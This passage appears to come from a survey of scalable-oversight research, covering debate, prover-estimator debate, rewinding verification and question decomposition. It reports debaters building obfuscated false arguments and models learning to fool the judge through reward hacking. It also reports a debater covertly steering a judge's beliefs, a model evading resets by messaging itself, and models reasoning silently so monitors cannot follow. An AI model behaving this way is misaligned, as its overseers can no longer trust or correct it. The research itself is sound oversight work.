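Suppose a debater supports a false claim with 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater can tell that the claim is false but not which step is wrong, so she gives each step a 99% chance of being right. She can only pick a step at random for the judge to examine. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge finds nothing wrong with that step, and the honest debater loses.

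The judge can't simply side with the debater who doubts the argument, because a dishonest debater could also claim there was a fault when the claim was true and all 100 steps were sound. The judge would see the same disagreement in both cases. To have a 90% chance of finding a single fault, the judge would have to check 90 of the 100 steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Judges would also have to be extremely sure of each step. If a sound argument has about 100 steps, a judge who is 99% sure of each one and treats them as independent will give the conclusion only a 37% chance of being true. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest arguments they examined often required the judge to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

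Arguments like this are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which requires finding out whether A is true. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds, one of 128 assertions is false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could build convincing arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

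Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and assert that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably say which, she could factor the number. A judge might learn to distrust this argument, since searching for factors is obviously harder than running the test, but the physics arguments had no such giveaway.

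Amplification has the same weakness. In a reply to a comment, one of the researchers explained that a tree can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. The tree then produces a wrong answer, and people can't always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

### When the reason is experience

The problem is worst for opaque intuition. Barnes and Christiano assumed that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalizing from data, and that debate verifies only the first. An experienced physicist may distrust an argument because its approach usually gets messy. That may be a good reason for her, but she can't turn it into a step that a layperson could check.

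The earlier experiments had deliberately avoided such cases. The team dropped a question about Slinky springs because videos showed what happens but nobody involved could explain why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater's only support for an answer was that people had seen it happen.

Even a debater who has an argument may not have one that would persuade the judge. Experts use concepts and shortcuts that they trust from experience. To persuade a layperson, they have to replace these with a much longer argument, and their expertise may not help them find a fault in it. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would make a layperson 90% confident. So a hunch helps in an ordinary debate only if the debater can use it to find the fault.

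One commenter suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote any unsupported passage in the other's. This works if the arguments are short enough to write. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later formalized this approach as doubly-efficient debate. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge may be impossibly long in a form people can judge. A debater defending a large piece of software, for instance, would have to document how and why every part of it works.

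### Betting against a doubt

The same three researchers proposed a different solution in 2025. In an ordinary debate, the doubter has to choose which step to attack. In prover-estimator debate, the doubter only has to say how likely each step is to be right, and the debater who made the argument has to show that these probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the current version, which works as follows:

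1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover commits to whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one of these combinations at random and works out whether the original claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the difference is in the other direction.
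5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. Once a subclaim is small enough, a human judge decides it, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

If *k* is the number of further splits before the judge decides, the prover's gain at each stage is

*a*(*z* − *p*)/*ρ*ᵏ.

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability, *z* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and *a* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number *ρ* sets how fast the stakes rise toward the end. At the first split of a debate with *d* splits, *k* equals *d*. The prover also gets a starting bonus of 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, including this bonus.

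Consider the same 100 steps in ten groups of ten, with *ρ* set to 4. The estimator initially gives the claim a 0% chance of being true. It cannot locate the fault, so it assumes that exactly one group is faulty and that all ten are equally likely. Each group then has a 90% chance of being sound, while the chance that all ten are sound is still 0%.

The prover picks a group and splits it into its ten steps. The estimator assigns a 90% chance that all ten are sound and a 10% chance that exactly one is faulty, so each step is 99% likely to be sound. The prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. If the prover can't tell where the fault is either, the judge finds the step sound 99 times in 100, and the prover gains 0.01 each time. The other time, the step is faulty and the prover loses 0.99. On average the prover gains nothing, whereas admitting that the claim was false would have earned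 it the bonus of 1/64, or about 0.016.

The estimator didn't have to find the flaw. Its unexplained judgment that the claim was false counted as evidence because the prover couldn't profitably bet against it. This improves on the ordinary debate, in which a debater with only that judgment would have lost 99 times in 100.

### Sound arguments that the method rejects

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first protects an honest prover, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable. Such a prover can earn at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. The second protects an honest estimator. For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average earnings to at most

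P(the prover answers correctly)/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*.

The estimator can make the term *η* as small as one likes by using more computation. Together, the guarantees mean that a debater does better by answering correctly than by lying.

An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim has probability at most *ε* of being changed to the wrong answer. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn ten of the 40 to eliminate the majority. If they pick the ten at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, while the majority is certain to disappear. The second probability is four times the first, so the argument is stable for *ρ* = 4.

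The argument with 100 steps is much more fragile, because a single fault ruins it. Suppose this time that every step is sound and the estimator lies by giving the same probabilities as before. The honest prover wins its bet on the last step but gains only 0.01. The bonus for agreeing on the truth would have been 0.016, so the estimator loses less by lying, and the method fails to reward a correct answer.

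Setting *ρ* to 10 fixes this, because the bonus shrinks to 0.001 and a debater no longer gains by lying. But the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ*ᵈ. For two splits, that is about 16 debates when *ρ* is 4 and 100 when it is 10. At 100, the method is no better than examining random steps until one is faulty.

The guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain from a delicate argument whose flaw nobody can find. To be safe, Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose a method that rejects some sound arguments, because it can't distinguish delicate true arguments from delicate false ones. They suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. A single false step can ruin a long proof, but a computer can check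 every line of a proof written in Lean.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and they corrected it. The corrected theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the truth, which nobody knows in the cases that matter. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for the ten in the example, so a practical debate would have to split claims into very few parts.

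Some intuitions should suit this method well. A model may use dozens of small signs, none of them decisive, to judge that a letter writer is only pretending to be a native speaker. If it can list the signs and people can assess each one, the argument still holds when a few are rejected. But if the model can't list them, the prover can't split the judgment into parts. The prover can't support its argument with an unexplained judgment, though an estimator can use one to resist that argument.

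### Human judgment as a black box

In these proofs, the human judge is an "oracle", a black box that answers any question in a single step. The proofs hold however the judge reaches an answer, so the judge may rely on intuition at the bottom of the tree. Irving and Marshall argued in 2025 that a result about such proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it "relativizes", meaning that it holds for any oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that this requirement excludes some of the most famous theorems about interactive proofs, though not the original theorem about debate.

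The oracle can also be a database or a sensor, and it could be a trained network. But the proofs take the oracle's answers to be correct by definition. A debate that used a network as the oracle could therefore establish that a conclusion follows from the network's intuitions, but it could not establish that those intuitions are right.

Treating people as an oracle can also hide how much work they have to do. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a form of doubly-efficient debate in which people don't always give the same answer to the same question. When one debater disputes the other's estimate of a probability, the judge settles it by sampling many answers. Even for a computation that is not very sensitive to errors, their formula requires millions of samples for one dispute. That number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but the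 method is not yet practical with people.

Holland and colleagues were instead concerned that a debater could influence what the judge believes about an unrelated question while the verdict on the original question remains correct. The judge overrules only estimates that are clearly off, so a debater can shade its estimates slightly without losing. Each shift conveys a little information, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So even a debate that reliably checks an answer doesn't let the overseer control what else she learns, and the model may choose what that is.

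### Rewinding a model

Debate also assumes that one of the two models is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi showed in 2026 that a judge can sometimes use a single untrusted model instead, if the computation is robust. A computation is *ε*-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. Guan and colleagues made this much more efficient by saving the model's state and returning to it.

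Their prover, a model, first works out a complete private record of the computation, including an answer to every oracle question. The verifier asks about one entry, resets the model to its state just after it finished the record, and asks about another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it no longer remembers the first question. This resembles the cross-examination that Barnes's team could only imitate with people. The method fails if the model can leave itself a message that the reset doesn't erase.

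The verifier uses some of its questions to check that the record is consistent and compares a random sample of the answers with the real oracle. If *ε* is 5%, a false result requires more than 5% of the answers to be wrong, so 59 random comparisons have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. The number of comparisons needed does not depend on how many answers the record contains.

Guan and colleagues tested the method with a digit-recognition program in place of the human judge. The computations consulted this program between 256 and about 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 consultations to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to less than one in a trillion. Verifying the largest computation took an eighth of the time needed to run it, not counting one-time preparation. This was a favorable case, because so few consultations were enough only if the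 computations could tolerate roughly 30% wrong answers.

Robustness excludes the argument with 100 steps and one fault, much as stability does. Rewinding removes the need for an honest opponent, but the prover still has to produce the entire record, so rewinding doesn't help when the version people can judge is too long to write.

### Checking an answer without its reasons

A person can check some answers without knowing how the model found them. Suppose a model is asked to multiply two large matrices. To check its answer, a person can multiply that answer by a random list of zeros and ones, then multiply the second original matrix by the same list and the first matrix by the result, and see whether the two outcomes match. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time.

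In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call this "verifiability without transparency" and ask when it works for people who make mistakes. In their model, a person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass but also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

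One of their examples is an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If 20 of 100 requirements are broken, 14 checks reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to less than 5%. If she wrongly fails one in 100 of the requirements that are met, she would still accept a perfect schedule 87% of the time after 14 checks. A single broken requirement is harder to find, even if no opponent put it there. She needs 299 random checks for the same protection, and at the same error rate she would then accept a perfect schedule only 5% of the time.

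Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with language models in both roles, on difficult science questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend. No people took part, so the experiments don't show how often human mistakes would spoil the checks.

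### Training models to debate

The one test of prover-estimator debate with trained models went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with the smallest model, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

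Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what a model can learn in training. Their evidence for that is weak. They could run only small models and shallow trees, and the largest model took four days for 120 rounds of training. They also didn't test any arguments with hidden faults. The result shows that the method doesn't work automatically, but it is little evidence of whether the method solves the problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it for.

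Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to debate made a judge more accurate, in this case on reading comprehension. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a more demanding test at Google DeepMind in 2026. One model, Alice, solved competition mathematics problems, and another, Bob, criticized the solutions. A third model decided whether Alice was right, and Alice's training depended on this verdict.

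Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. The judge's scores for her solutions kept rising, while their accuracy peaked early and then fell. With Bob, accuracy rose further and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training on the judge's verdicts alone and the best from training on the correct answers.

Bob also learned to fool the judge by using capital letters and declaring that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of Bob's criticism. A prompt in the full paper (2026) limits the visible reply to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that such a limit may also keep out substantive criticism of subtle mistakes. If so, it would hurt most when a flaw takes many words to explain.

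Studying these effects may not require training. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* had models generate several contributions to a debate and keep the best, on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20% to 40%, and longer debates made it harder to fool the judge. But improving both debaters worked no better than improving one against a fixed critic, which is some evidence that competition between the debaters doesn't produce the benefit.

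*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from only one model. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, so breaking an argument into small steps doesn't make up for a judge's inability to assess them.

Recent results with human judges are less encouraging, though they come from simpler methods. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions and access to a language model that was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, no better than always accepting the model's answer.

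In a larger experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answers and could research them online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates, in which an opponent could have pointed out what the participants had missed.

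## 2020 to 2026: decomposition with language models in place of people

Ought's groups of people needed an hour or more for questions that one person could answer in ten minutes. A language model answers a subquestion in seconds, so after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers could run far more trees and measure the results properly.

Using a model also changes what knowledge a tree contains. In Christiano's 2018 training loop, the model began by answering at random and learned only from answers that a human had helped put together. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before it gets a subquestion. All of that knowledge is available at every node, including whatever the model can't explain.

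### Intuition at the leaves

One of Christiano's examples of intuition was the feeling that some code will be hard to maintain. Suppose a model has this feeling about the code that calculates refunds for an online shop. A tree might split the question like this:

| Question | Answer | How a person could check it |
|---|---|---|
| In how many places does the code assume that prices are in pounds? | 9 | Search the code |
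| How likely is the shop to add other currencies within two years? | 80% | Wait two years |
| If it does, how likely is a programmer to overlook one of the nine places? | 75% | No direct way |
| Root: how likely is this to cause a fault? | 60% | Multiply 80% by 75% |

This is more useful than a verdict alone, because the reader learns that the concern is about currencies and can confirm that there are nine places to change. But the model gave no reason for either percentage, and if they had been 60% and 50%, the result would have been 30% and the code would have looked fine.

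The tree could split the 75% into further questions: whether the nine places look alike, whether comments mark them, and whether the shop's automatic tests would catch an omission. People can check some of this, for example by changing only eight of the places and running the tests. But somebody still has to judge by impression how much each of these matters to a programmer in a hurry. Each level of the tree replaces part of the intuition with facts people can check and leaves the rest to the level below.

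Trees of human workers have the same limit, since people also rely on steps they can't split further. But people share many of each other's intuitions and have some idea when to distrust them. A model's intuition may be better than any person's, or it may depend on an accident of its training data, and a reader can't tell which from an answer like "75%".

A language model at the leaves would also remove Dai's translation problem, because a worker could ask it for the French translation. The tree would then translate as well as the model, but only because the model was doing the translating. It would be no easier to check the translation or to find out what the model had detected in the original.

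People can sometimes trust leaf answers because of their track record, as with the stock-market program's forecasts. This works for code because people usually discover its faults, but it wouldn't help with the diamond in the vault.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

In an early test, EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models, chose arithmetic, where the leaves need hardly any intuition. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic, so there was plenty of room for improvement. After ten worked examples, it had to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either at once or by rewriting them one operation at a time:

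(9 + −2 × 7) × 6 = (9 + −14) × 6 = −5 × 6 = −30.

GPT-3 wrote all these steps in a single reply, so nothing was isolated. EleutherAI also tried a branching task that was closer to an amplification tree. For example, let

*f*(*x*) = 4(*x* − 1) + 4(*x* + 2) and *g*(*x*) = 5*f*(*x* + 2) + 2*f*(*x* − 1).

To find *g*(3), GPT-3 first had to work out that it needed *f*(5) and *f*(2). Further prompts gave it those as separate questions, with the answers 44 and 20, and another prompt asked it to combine them into 260. These are the percentages of correct answers:

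| Depth | Nested expression, at once | Nested expression, in steps | Branching functions, at once | Branching functions, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40 | 66.35 | 2.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 39.45 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 17.20 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The improvement on nested expressions did not come just from the extra computation a longer reply allows. When EleutherAI padded the direct version with blank spaces to the same length, GPT-3 did slightly worse.

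Accuracy still fell quickly with depth, because one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If every level were as hard as the first and mistakes were independent, accuracy would fall from 66% to 44% and then 29%. It fell to 39% and then 17%, so the steps must have become harder. At depth 3, almost half of the replies didn't have the right form, often because GPT-3 made mistakes with the brackets.

The branching results may understate what splitting could do. An example prompt that EleutherAI published gives *f*(5) as 5 and then calculates with the correct value, 44. If GPT-3 received prompts like this, it may have learned to disregard its own subanswers.

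Splitting problems into steps made no real difference on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. Guessing would give 20%, and GPT-3 scored 20.8% after seeing examples without working and 22.5% after seeing examples with it. EleutherAI suspected that the examples were too messy and that they left out the hardest part. For instance, a written solution might divide a distance by a speed without explaining how its author knew to do so. GPT-3 could imitate the written steps, but it still had to recognise for itself which steps a new problem called for.

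### Reading medical papers in pieces

Ought applied decomposition to real questions in Elicit, its research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The team started with a crude way of splitting a task, ran it on papers for which they knew the answers, looked through the steps to find where it had failed, improved that step, and repeated the process.

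One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and asked a version of GPT-3 about it. For 48 trials, that method was right 71% of the time about whether there was a placebo, and the improved method was right 98% of the time. Correct descriptions of the placebo rose from 5 of 20 to 13 of 20. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% on questions about how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers on language processing.

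Reppert and colleagues had designed one part of the placebo method to follow their own reasoning. It had the model list the groups in a trial, check whether one of them looked like a placebo group, and then check whether participants could tell which group they were in. Another part asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Surprisingly, this second part produced almost all of the gain. Whenever the first part found a placebo group, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it reached no conclusion. A program that just searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" got 94%, although it could describe only 10% of the placebos.

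So splitting helped mainly because the model couldn't make good use of a long paper, and much less because the steps captured how a person thinks.

One of the most effective steps produced no reasons. The program scored a paragraph as more relevant the less likely the model thought it was that the answer was "not mentioned" in it. For the question of how well participants had kept to a treatment, this raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%. A developer could look at what the model would have written instead for a hint of what it had found, but the tree used only a number that summarized the model's impression.

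Reppert and colleagues could find faulty steps because they had the correct answers, which nobody has when the model knows something that people don't. They also thought that decomposition did better only because models were still weak, and that without better tools, training on results alone would "eventually crush" it.

### What isolation costs and what it buys

A model can also write out its reasoning without isolation, in a single text called a chain of thought. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, compared the two approaches on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using an early version of Claude. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the isolated version, one copy of the model answered when The Shins formed (1996), another answered when Paramore formed (2004), and a third saw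 the original question with both answers. In an intermediate version, the model asked and answered the same kind of subquestions in a single text.

The researchers tested whether the model's answer depended on the steps it had written, a property they called faithfulness. In one test, they planted a mistake in a step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. If the model then chose that answer without mentioning the suggestion, its written reasoning had left out something that influenced its choice.

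| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought, though the model still did 2.1 points better than when it answered immediately. But its answers depended much more on the stated steps. Writing subquestions alone (the middle column) made the model sensitive to planted mistakes, but also more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Only isolation helped with that, because a copy that sees just the question about Paramore doesn't see the user's suggestion.

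The effect on accuracy depended on the kind of question. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts as in the question about the bands, accuracy rose from 77.0% when the model answered immediately to 83.0% when it answered isolated subquestions. On elementary science questions, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. The drop is only seven questions out of 300, but splitting plausibly does little for questions that depend on general familiarity with a subject.

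These tests don't show how a model arrived at a subanswer, which matters a great deal for opaque intuition. If someone changes 1996 to 2010, a faithful model should change its final answer, and the isolated version is more likely to do so. But the model may have read 1996 in a reliable source or guessed it from the style of the band's name, and the test doesn't show which. A tree's final answer can therefore follow faithfully from its subanswers even when the origin of those subanswers is completely opaque.

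The test with planted mistakes isn't a perfect measure of faithfulness either, because a model can also keep its original answer by noticing the mistake and correcting it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to see the model's actual reasoning and compare it with what the model wrote.

### Stronger models gain less from splitting

The most recent detailed comparison covers accuracy but not faithfulness. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,433 factual questions from six collections. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models had to answer without looking anything up.

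Each model answered in three ways. It answered the question directly, or with a list of subquestions in front of it, or through isolated subquestions, each of which contained only the answers it needed from earlier ones. People had checked every list of subquestions, so a model that answered them all correctly was bound to get the right final answer. These are the results for five of the models, as simple averages over the six collections:

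| Model | Correct when asked directly | Change with the list | Change when isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 points | +12.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

Splitting questions helped the weaker models a lot, partly because such models can have the facts but fail to combine them. According to Reppert and colleagues, Press and colleagues found in 2022 that models that answered every subquestion correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

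The three strongest models, all from 2025, were less accurate with isolated subquestions in 16 of 18 comparisons. GPT-5.1 lost the most, 7.8 points, on MuSiQue, the collection that was hardest for it. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list of subquestions alone did not lower accuracy on average, so the loss came from isolation, not from how people had split the questions.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that strong models already carry out the necessary steps internally. GPT-5.1 could also reason before answering a direct question, so it had a chance to split the question itself. In that case, handling each part in isolation only takes away context, as it did for the worker who had to translate *avocat* without seeing the sentence.

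Even when splitting a question doesn't improve the answer, it can help people decide whether to trust it. If the direct answer differs from the one reached through isolated subquestions, at least one is wrong. Madhwal and colleagues had the models say "I don't know" in these cases, and this detected wrong answers better than standard uncertainty measures did. It works because a model's made-up answers tend to vary more than the ones it has learned.

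Agreement between the two answers is much weaker evidence when a model is consistently wrong. If its training data repeated the same false date many times, it will give that date however people ask. A model that always overestimates how often programmers overlook things would make the refund code look bad whether it answered directly or through a tree. Comparing the answers is therefore a partial check, and it doesn't show why the model gave either one.

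### Where splitting helps

Splitting remains useful when the parts are largely independent. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) tested models on difficult science questions that they had answered correctly in all three attempts. When ten such questions shared a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points. Giving each question its own workspace avoids this loss, which affects even a strong model.

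It also helps when an ordinary program does part of the work. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a program assembled the commands that a task needed, and the models only had to make small choices. Nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Anthropic's Claude Fable, then scored the same at choosing an operation. The smallest one finished in 11.3 seconds instead of 92.3, even though it answered 41 questions instead of 31, because its answers were much shorter. The paper concludes that "decomposition has a floor", because the models did not all score the same on a labeling step that nobody had split and that still depended on each model's own judgment.

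A comparison of small models also suggests that much of the skill lies in carrying out the subtasks. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) tested every pairing of three sizes of Qwen2.5, with one model splitting the task and another carrying out the subtasks. A larger model improved the results in either role, but more when it carried out the subtasks. This counts somewhat against the hope that a tree of weaker models could match a much stronger one if the question were split well.

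More steps aren't always better, even when the steps aren't isolated. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as splitting one large choice into a series of smaller ones, and uses this to explain why reasoning has a best length. Each smaller choice is easier, but every additional one is another chance to go wrong. Running several lines of reasoning in parallel protects against a single mistake. However, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lines may contradict each other, and that a vote among them fails when the most common answer is wrong.

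### Solving hard problems without writing anything down

Much of this research relies on models needing to write out their reasoning. GPT-3 could barely evaluate a nested expression unless it wrote down each step, so anyone could read how it had reached its answer. Newer models depend less on writing down their steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a decline in several properties that let people follow what a model is doing, including its need for written reasoning.

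The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Until recently, the limit was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

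Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of a language model's initial training, so this ability improves even if nobody aims for it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this relationship.

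A likely reason is that people leave out steps when they write. The solutions in MathQA don't show how the writer recognized which formula to use. A model that has to predict the next line of such a solution does better if it can also choose the formula without writing out the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's design have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra uses a design called recurrent depth. According to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, this design lets the model work on a problem repeatedly before it answers. A chain of thought also lets a model return to a problem several times, but each pass leaves text behind.

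When a model writes down its intermediate results, a tree of workers can reach more of what it knows, because much of the splitting is already done and workers can check the results one by one. They still can't see how the model got from each result to the next. A worker with 15 minutes and a good knowledge of mathematics could redo a step that takes a student 6 minutes. If the step takes a student 40 minutes, she would have to split it herself, without any intermediate results to start from.

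The same thing happens inside a tree when the workers are models. If a model can multiply 351 by 5019 directly, the other three nodes are unnecessary and the tree shrinks to a single node. Developers could still require the smaller questions, but the results for GPT-5.1 suggest that this might make the answers worse.

But a problem that a model solves silently may still have a solution that people can read, and competition problems are designed to have one. A model might name house 204 as soon as it sees the street puzzle, but people could still work out the answer through Pell's equation. The 40 minutes measure how much GPT-6 Astra can do when it writes no working. They don't measure how much is impossible to write down, or how often the model works silently in ordinary use.

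Asking the model for its steps afterwards would answer only part of the question. If other workers can follow those steps to the same answer, then the answer can be reached in steps, and the tree can reproduce and check it. But the model may not have taken those steps itself, as when Claude said that it had carried the 1. If the steps turn out to be useless, the model may just be bad at explaining, and somebody else may find better ones.
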